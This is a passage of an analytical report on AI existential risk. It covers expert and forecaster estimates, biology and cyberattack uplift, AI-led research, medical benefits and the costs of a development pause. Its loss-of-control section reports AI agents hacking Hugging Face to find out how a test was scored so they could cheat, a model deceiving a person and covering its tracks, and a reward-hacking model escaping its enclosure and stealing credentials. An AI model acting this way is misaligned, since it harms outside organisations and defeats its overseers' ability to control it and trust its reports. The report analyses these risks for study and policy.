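The superforecasters' figures in the table imply roughly a 6 percent chance of a global catastrophe from causes other than AI. If one such catastrophe in a hundred led to permanent collapse, the existential risk would be about 0.06 percent. If one in five did, it would be 1.2 percent. People who agree on how likely a catastrophe is can therefore differ twentyfold in their estimates of existential risk because they make different assumptions about recovery.

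There are good reasons to expect recovery from most disasters. People live in almost every climate, and survivors would have crops, livestock, tools and libraries that the first farmers lacked. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without ending its civilisation. But survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who began the Industrial Revolution. They might also face a damaged climate, or a pathogen that was still spreading. A society that rebuilt would have to survive the risks of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering again.

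Two estimates in Aird's database show how uncertain this is. David Denkenberger, who studies ways to feed people after a catastrophe, modelled how much a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential. He sent a survey to 31 researchers and received seven responses, including his own. His model puts the expected loss at about 0.29 percent for every year that the threat of such a war continues, or about a quarter over a century. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051 percent a year, or about 5 percent over a century. Both are far above Ord's 0.1 percent, partly because they also count a war that leaves survivors with a permanently poorer future. If Denkenberger is roughly right, governments could reduce the long-term danger by preparing to grow food without much sunlight, even if they did not make war less likely.

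## How much danger AI adds

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought AI more likely than nuclear war or engineered pathogens to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.4 percent. These figures are opinions about an unprecedented event. Researchers have since measured what AI systems can do in laboratories and on computer networks, and in the summer of 2026 they investigated systems that had escaped their developers' control. The measurements are firmer evidence than the forecasts, but they concern much smaller harms.

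### What AI researchers answer

The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline, so someone who fears a catastrophe in 2500 can give the same answer as someone who fears one in 2030. By contrast, *p(doom)*, the popular shorthand for such estimates, usually means the probability of extinction this century, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*.

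In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, while the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move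 the median from 5 to 10 percent.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups responded at similar rates, but worried and unworried people within each group could still have replied at different rates.

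Wording made a large difference to the answers to other questions in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a reason not to read much into whether the answer about extinction is 5 or 10 percent.

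Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question and reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. A researcher can put the risk at 10 percent and worry more about something else without contradiction, but one who firmly expected a one in ten chance of extinction soon would probably mention it first. Many of the researchers who give such figures may therefore hold them loosely or have a distant future in mind. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed over the next five years, with 34 percent in the 2024 survey favouring faster development and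 34 percent favouring slower.

Who is asked matters even more. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. These answers are hardly independent confirmation, since the models learned from text that includes published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher answers, about 13 percent at the top of the price range and 7 percent at the bottom. Greater capability might explain the difference, but price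 is a poor measure of capability. Kauk worries that chatbots could lead people to believe in a consensus that human experts have never reached.

Other expert panels have assessed smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. A million deaths is far too few for a global catastrophe, and a computer failure could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

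### Why the forecasters did not converge

The tournament's experts and superforecasters argued for months, but the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI stayed about eight times the superforecasters'. One reason is that new evidence can move two people in the same direction without making them agree. Suppose both groups accept that some discovery is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The superforecasters should move from 0.4 to about 1.2 percent and the experts from 3 to about 8.5 percent. Both groups would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the experts' estimate would still be about seven times the superforecasters'.

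People who disagree about how much danger AI adds would have to agree on where to start before their estimates could get closer. Those who begin with how rarely predicted catastrophes happen will start with a low estimate, while those who begin with the difficulty of controlling a machine more capable than its makers will start with a much higher one. No record of past cases shows which starting point is better.

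The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

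The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity, whether by extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Because this question also covers lesser harms, the longer period can't explain all of the agreement. But the agreement suggests that many sceptics doubt that a disaster would be fast or complete more than they doubt that AI is dangerous.

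### What insiders said in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" above 10 percent. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which could shorten the period by several years. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving his own view rather than Anthropic's and considered the risk from current models low. His forecast is therefore about systems that developers have not yet built.

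*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a time limit. It also reports a 70 percent estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI that applies only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

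| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
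| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | September 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year. That is about ten times Ord's rate for all other dangers combined, and about two hundred times the superforecasters' rate for AI. The comparison is crude, because much of the risk from AI may be step risk, which is not spread evenly over time.

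The insiders are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Irving and Nanda spoke in an interview series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. People often join safety teams because they already think the danger is large, and someone who thinks it is negligible has little reason to give such an interview.

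Insiders see AI systems before the public does, so their reports about those systems deserve more attention than their percentage estimates of the danger. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

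### Biology

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology is a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks resembling those involved in producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

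Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by roughly three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if thousands of people tried.

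The result is also relevant to the argument that AI will greatly increase the number of people able to make a pathogen. Most of the novices failed even with an expert-sounding assistant, which suggests that a lack of practical skill is a large obstacle, as well as a lack of knowledge.

Newer models are more worrying in the hands of people who already have that skill. In its June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. No similar trial of beginners with 2026 models had appeared by early October. In September Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research,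 according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. The blocked attempts show that some people want such help, but we can't tell from them how many others, if any, got it unnoticed.

Turning a design for a virus into a pandemic is still hard. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He says the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more capable system could trick a person into doing the work. Nate Soares thinks it could use an automated laboratory instead.

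Xing's argument is strong against any single attempt, but the total risk also depends on how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must succeed at design, production and release, and has a 10 percent chance at each. One attempt then has a one in a thousand chance of success, and ten attempts carry a total risk of about 1 percent. If AI raises the chance of a good design to 90 percent and the number of attempts to a hundred, the total risk rises to about 60 percent, although each attempt still has a more than 99 percent chance of failing. Success here means only that someone releases a dangerous pathogen. Whether civilisation survives would depend on how the pathogen spreads and how well people respond, which neither the trial nor the system card measures.

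### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By September OpenAI had placed its newer model, Astra, at the highest level of its own scale for cyber risk.

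The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute's result therefore shows that AI can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help, but not how often it would succeed against a well-defended bank. Many hospitals and small companies, though, are defended more like the simulated network than like such a bank.

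Amodei warned in September that within a year a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as The Week reports. That would be a disaster, with power, payments and medical care failing in many places at once. But people could disconnect machines, restore backups and operate some equipment by hand, and a computer failure kills people only by disrupting systems that depend on computers. A cyberattack would threaten civilisation only if it started a nuclear war or kept food and water systems down for months across much of the world. The simulation tests neither scenario. Hacking skill may matter more because a misaligned system could use it to copy itself, obtain money and evade the people trying to shut it down.

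### Loss of control

Until 2026, most evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes came from artificial tests. That July, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. SMARTmania reports that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

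The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says that the researchers running the test hadn't known what the agents were doing, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic, for example, said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

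In August the UK institute reported another case. According to The Week, an Anthropic model the institute was testing assumed a false identity, tried to persuade a person to plant malicious software and covered its tracks when that failed. Anthropic also published an experiment on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. In a later simulated test, that model broke out of its enclosure, stole login details and attacked other systems to finish its task. The Hugging Face attack had already shown that AI can escape into the real world. Financial Express treats experiments like Anthropic's as controlled tests that don't show this.

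These cases make several steps in the theory of AI takeover more believable. Systems pursued an unintended goal, worked together, deceived people and harmed outsiders. In the largest case, their developer took at least a week to recognise what had happened. The cases are also good reason for anyone who was counting on near-perfect human oversight to rely on it less.

Still, these agents were far from a system that could end civilisation. They were taking a test in which hacking was the assigned task. METR's account attributes the attack mainly to curiosity about the scoring, and a system seeking a better score has much less reason to fight its operators for years than one aiming for lasting power. A takeover would also require the system to control electricity, factories and perhaps weapons, and to defeat people who knew about it and were trying to stop it, none of which the July agents did.

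The number of incidents is also weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

### AI that speeds up AI research

These dangers would arrive sooner if AI systems accelerated their own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, and the group disagreed about when it might happen. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement,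 in which each AI system helps to build a better one.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as recursive self-improvement. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 26 percent of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 thought AI could already improve itself recursively. About 30 percent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll was small, and "major risk" could mean many things. Some systems can already propose and test changes to their own code, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that results like these don't by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

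AI can contribute to AI research without causing such an acceleration, which happens only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If every later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and in principle any number could fit into five years. If every later doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, because the easy ideas run out, ten doublings take about 26 years.

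Anthropic published the most detailed company evidence in September 2026. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. These findings are consistent because even if Claude's 26 percent took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would go at most 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time research takes, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding what to try.

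However, the lack of a doubling is weak evidence against an explosion that has only just begun. In the example where each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last, the pace reaches about twice its starting level only in the fourth doubling, which begins after more than two years. Anthropic was also measuring its own work, and used its own models to rate how much of that work Claude led. If an outside group timed comparable projects with and without AI, the results would be better evidence of whether each improvement speeds up the next.

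## What benefits AI brings and which other dangers it could reduce

People who want more capable AI to arrive soon expect it to raise economic output, speed up medicine and science, and protect humanity from other catastrophes. Economists have measured its effect on some kinds of output quite closely. In medicine, there are a few strong results and many unfinished trials. Most of the case that AI would protect against catastrophes still consists of plausible mechanisms.

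### Economic output

Programmers took up AI early and much of their work is public, so software is a good place to look for AI's effect on output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

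The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how tight this limit is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that follows, both starting at 1, and suppose for simplicity that they matter equally. Output is then

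Y = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent. Larger gains require AI to take over some of the human steps as well.

The study found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, which could be valuable without appearing in a marketplace.

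Other measurements are mixed. Demirer and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners use AI most but experienced programmers get the productivity gains. In August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 37 percent of firms across business as a whole saw any effect of AI on their earnings, a share that had not grown. On this evidence, a short delay would have had a modest economic cost so far, though the cost could be much higher once AI does more of the work that now limits output.

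### Medicine

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is probably the most advanced drug that AI helped to design. Its developer, Takeda, reports that about 70 percent of patients in its main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a later trial against a rival pill, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rival's rate, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide on approval in early 2027.

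How much AI contributed is less clear. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that the drug's discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and that people disagree about when to call a drug "AI-discovered". By its count, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that the drug's developers took 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug, compared with the usual three to four years. Patients' lungs then improved in a trial, but it enrolled only 71 people. The next trial will treat 320 patients for a year and run until the end of 2029, according to City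 News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

AI saved about two years at the start of this process, but patients still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works. By the FDA's typical durations, the three phases of human trials can take up to about six and a half years. If discovery takes 18 months instead of three and a half years, the total falls from about ten years to eight. Regulators must then review the results, factories must make the drug, and doctors must prescribe it. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, quoted by City News Service, said that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

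AI would probably help more by doubling the share of drug candidates that succeed than by finding each candidate two years sooner. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, regulators approve only about 12 percent of candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades. Doubling it would produce twice as many medicines from the same trials. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from the second phase of trials, compared with 29 percent across the industry. But a 2024 analysis put the AI companies' rate at about 40 percent and concluded that this was no better than usual. The two rates for AI drugs are close, so whether these drugs appear to do better depends largely on which conventional drugs they are compared with. Both rates are also based on a small number of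 drugs.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company set 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. After 21 hours they had a shortlist of 20, and one agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd version of the enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic says such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

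Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside scientists called the results interesting but preliminary. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that the enzyme was already known, as Anthropic acknowledged. The company's claim is about the pattern beside the enzyme.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. He had shared key findings with Claude while using it for his work, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic denied this in a press statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), saying that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

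Even if Claude made the discovery independently, the benefit to the world is the time it saved, which is less than a year if Mestre's team would have published within that period. The case is good evidence that AI can search biological data very quickly, but weak evidence that medicine would have waited long for the result without it.

### Protection against other catastrophes

AI could also save lives by making other disasters less likely. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools for foreseeing dangers, reaching agreements and dealing with particular threats. It explains how these tools might help but does not report trials of them.

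AI could search test results and hospital records for unusual patterns, and so detect a new disease while there is still time to contain it. If infections double every three days, health officials who notice the outbreak a week earlier face about a fifth as many cases. This depends on someone collecting samples and officials acting on the warning.

AI could also design vaccines faster, but design is often a small part of the time it takes to produce one. In 2020 Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Faster design could have saved only days. AI would help more if it could shorten testing and manufacture, or if nobody knew how to make a vaccine for the virus.

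Computer security is the clearest case where people have already used AI for defence. Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite and helped fix it before release. Better security would also make it harder for people to steal powerful models and for a misaligned model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Forethought adds that limiting theft could make it easier for developers to agree not to race.

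Forecasting tools might warn governments of dangers they would otherwise miss. In one small test, a start-up called BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several drug trials before the results were known, and KSL reports that five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time, so the record is promising but short. Global catastrophes also give a forecaster far fewer results to learn from than drug trials do.

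AI could also help verify treaties. Two countries may both want to limit a weapon but refuse inspections for fear that the inspectors will learn other military secrets. Forethought suggests that an AI inspector could examine the sensitive material and report only whether the country was complying. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems deceived people and broke into computers, make that trust harder to justify. An AI inspector also wouldn't help countries that don't want an agreement. Other AI tools for reaching agreements could do harm, for example if a small group used them to hold on to power or a government used them to make its threats more credible.

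### Speeding up protection first

Many of these proposals are examples of differential technological development, the strategy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. In the 2002 paper that introduced the idea, Bostrom argued that people can rarely prevent a profitable technology but can often affect which technologies come first. In biology, he wanted vaccines, protective equipment and diagnostic tests to arrive before new weapons. He then also counted superintelligence among the protective technologies, because he thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that having it early would help with other dangers.

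*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares the strategy in its title with low-emission energy, which reduces harm from climate change by replacing a more harmful technology. The paper says the strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and finds that both are sometimes possible.

For example, suppose that criminals will be able to use an AI hacking tool in 12 months and that hospitals will have a defence against it in 15. Delaying all AI by a year would leave the three-month gap unchanged, but having the defence ready four months sooner, without speeding up the hacking tool, would close it. Forethought prefers speeding up useful tools partly because one group can do it alone, for example by collecting the training data, while a delay usually requires many developers to agree.

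An outside group may bring the most profitable protective tools forward by only weeks or months, because companies will soon build them anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also considers whether protective tools would speed up AI in general. Negotiation software probably wouldn't, but progress in automating one kind of research might help automate others.

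A more serious objection is that the same capability often serves both attack and defence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that a system that tests a network for weaknesses can help the network's owner repair them or a criminal exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

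According to Bostrom, advances that help attack and defence equally are usually "neutral" for security. But equal help with the technical work can still favour attackers, because defenders have more left to do afterwards. A vaccine has to pass trials and reach millions of people, while a terrorist can release a virus without testing it. Hospitals have to install every important software patch, because a criminal can get in through a single machine they missed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have large advantages in both biology and critical infrastructure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same concern as Bostrom, that some future technologies may be too hard to defend against.

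One response is differential access, which means giving defenders a powerful capability before others can use it, or with fewer restrictions. That gives them time for slow defensive work, but only until someone steals the model or another developer releases an equally capable one. Holding back a dangerous capability can also hinder defence, because software companies can't use AI to repair flaws that no AI can yet find.

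### What a year of delay would cost

Suppose developers stop improving frontier models for one year while everyone continues to use the existing ones, and that progress then resumes as before. To estimate how many lives this would cost, let B(t) be the number of deaths that newer models would have prevented in year t without the delay. With the delay, the number is B(t − 1). Adding up the difference from the first year to year T gives

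[B(1) − B(0)] + [B(2) − B(1)] + … + [B(T) − B(T − 1)] = B(T)

because everything else cancels and B(0) is zero. The total cost by any date is therefore the number of deaths that newer models would have prevented in that year alone. For as long as the new treatments would still have been in trials, the delay costs no lives through medicine. Once they would have been in wide use, it has cost a full year of their benefit.

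About 62 million people die each year from all causes. That figure is based on evidence, but the other inputs are assumptions, and the one about trials is the only one there is much evidence for.

| Input | Status | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | Evidence | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share that AI-based medicine would eventually prevent each year | Assumption | 2% | 10% | 50% |
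| Share of the year's delay that reaches patients | Assumption, guided by evidence on trials | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the benefit that needs newer models | Assumption | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Deaths caused by the delay | Result | About 78,000 | About 1.6 million | About 28 million |

In the middle case, AI-based medicine would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, or 6.2 million a year. If trials are the bottleneck and researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a model that arrives a year late may delay treatments by only six months, so the delay would lead to 3.1 million deaths rather than 6.2 million. People could also get half of the benefit from models they already have, which halves the number again to about 1.6 million. If a new drug takes about eight years to develop, most of these deaths would come at least eight years after the delay.

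The high estimate is about 360 times the low one. The result depends most on the share of deaths that AI could prevent, and current trials provide little evidence about that share. Someone who expects superintelligence to nearly end ageing, as Bostrom does, would put it close to 100 percent. With the other middle inputs unchanged, a year's delay would then lead to about 15 million more deaths. The success of a psoriasis pill is almost no evidence about whether superintelligence could nearly end ageing.

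Another way to measure the harm of delay is by the fall in extinction risk that would offset it. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 1.6 million deaths are equivalent to about 0.02 percentage points of extinction risk. On the high estimate, the figure is about 0.34 points. This comparison counts only people alive today and treats every death equally. Counting years of life instead would lower the estimated harm if the treatments mainly helped old people live slightly longer, and raise it if they reversed ageing.

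Delay would also prolong other dangers if newer models could reduce them. Ord's estimates imply that the risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI is about 0.09 percent a year. Suppose newer models would halve that risk, which is purely an assumption. If each such catastrophe killed everyone, another year without the protection would lead to about 3.9 million deaths on average, more than twice the deaths from delayed medical benefits in the middle case. The same calculation gives about 40,000 deaths with the superforecasters' much lower estimate of extinction risk. But they thought smaller disasters far more likely, and their forecasts for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity imply an average of 300,000 deaths or more.

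With Ord's figure and the middle medical estimate, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.07 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. But if newer models helped attackers more than defenders, delay would also reduce the other dangers, and the required fall would be smaller than the 0.02 points needed to offset the delay to medicine alone.

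## Whether slowing down would make AI safer

On the middle estimates, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction from AI by only a small fraction of a percentage point. That would be easy to achieve if the risk is 10 percent and safety research works. But a delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to develop safer systems and rivals don't build dangerous ones first.

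### What a month of safety research might buy

Suppose a government promises to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no new level of AI capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that whether the government can keep both promises depends mostly on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk.

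Gan's model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A company can use its computing power to serve customers, to make its AI more capable or to make it safer. At full speed, 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to capability and 5 percent to safety. At that pace, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months.

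These figures for time and danger come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. In the example, strict regulation could also cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. At the usual 5 percent share, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a figure Gan calls the fitted productivity.

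The hazard rate in the model is

(danger of using the current model + danger of advancing to the next) · e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves whenever S rises by about 0.69. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, so catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. Gan's ceiling, for three leading companies together, is 0.0492 a month. Getting from one to the other means dividing the hazard by 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

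Under the two promises, the company has 30 months (the original 18 plus a year's delay), but it also has to develop the new models in that time. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted figure, 30 months wouldn't be enough under any plan.

Gan proposes that an AI company put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. A milder version shortens the research period and leaves more computing power for customers.

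| Plan | Safety productivity (fitted = 100%) | Chance of catastrophe | Value of customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The year-long plan would feel worse than a 13 percent loss suggests, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The loss is that small only because services would be far more valuable afterwards. It is hard to imagine companies or voters accepting that wait.

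Gan's model can't show that delay is worthwhile, because it starts from Gan's judgement that delay is worthwhile and works out what follows. If the same year of regulation cut the risk only from 75 to 70 percent, safety research would be about a sixth as productive, and by the same formula the company would need at least six years to get below the ceiling. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would do harm. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals, which limits the computing power companies spend on capability, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

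### When to spend the time

Gan finds that a pause usually does most good at the start, because knowledge gained early makes every later stage safer and waiting adds little risk while the current model is fairly safe. At the usual level of safety research, an extra month of waiting is no longer worthwhile after about month 16 of the 18, when the model in use is already very dangerous and little time is left for new knowledge to help.

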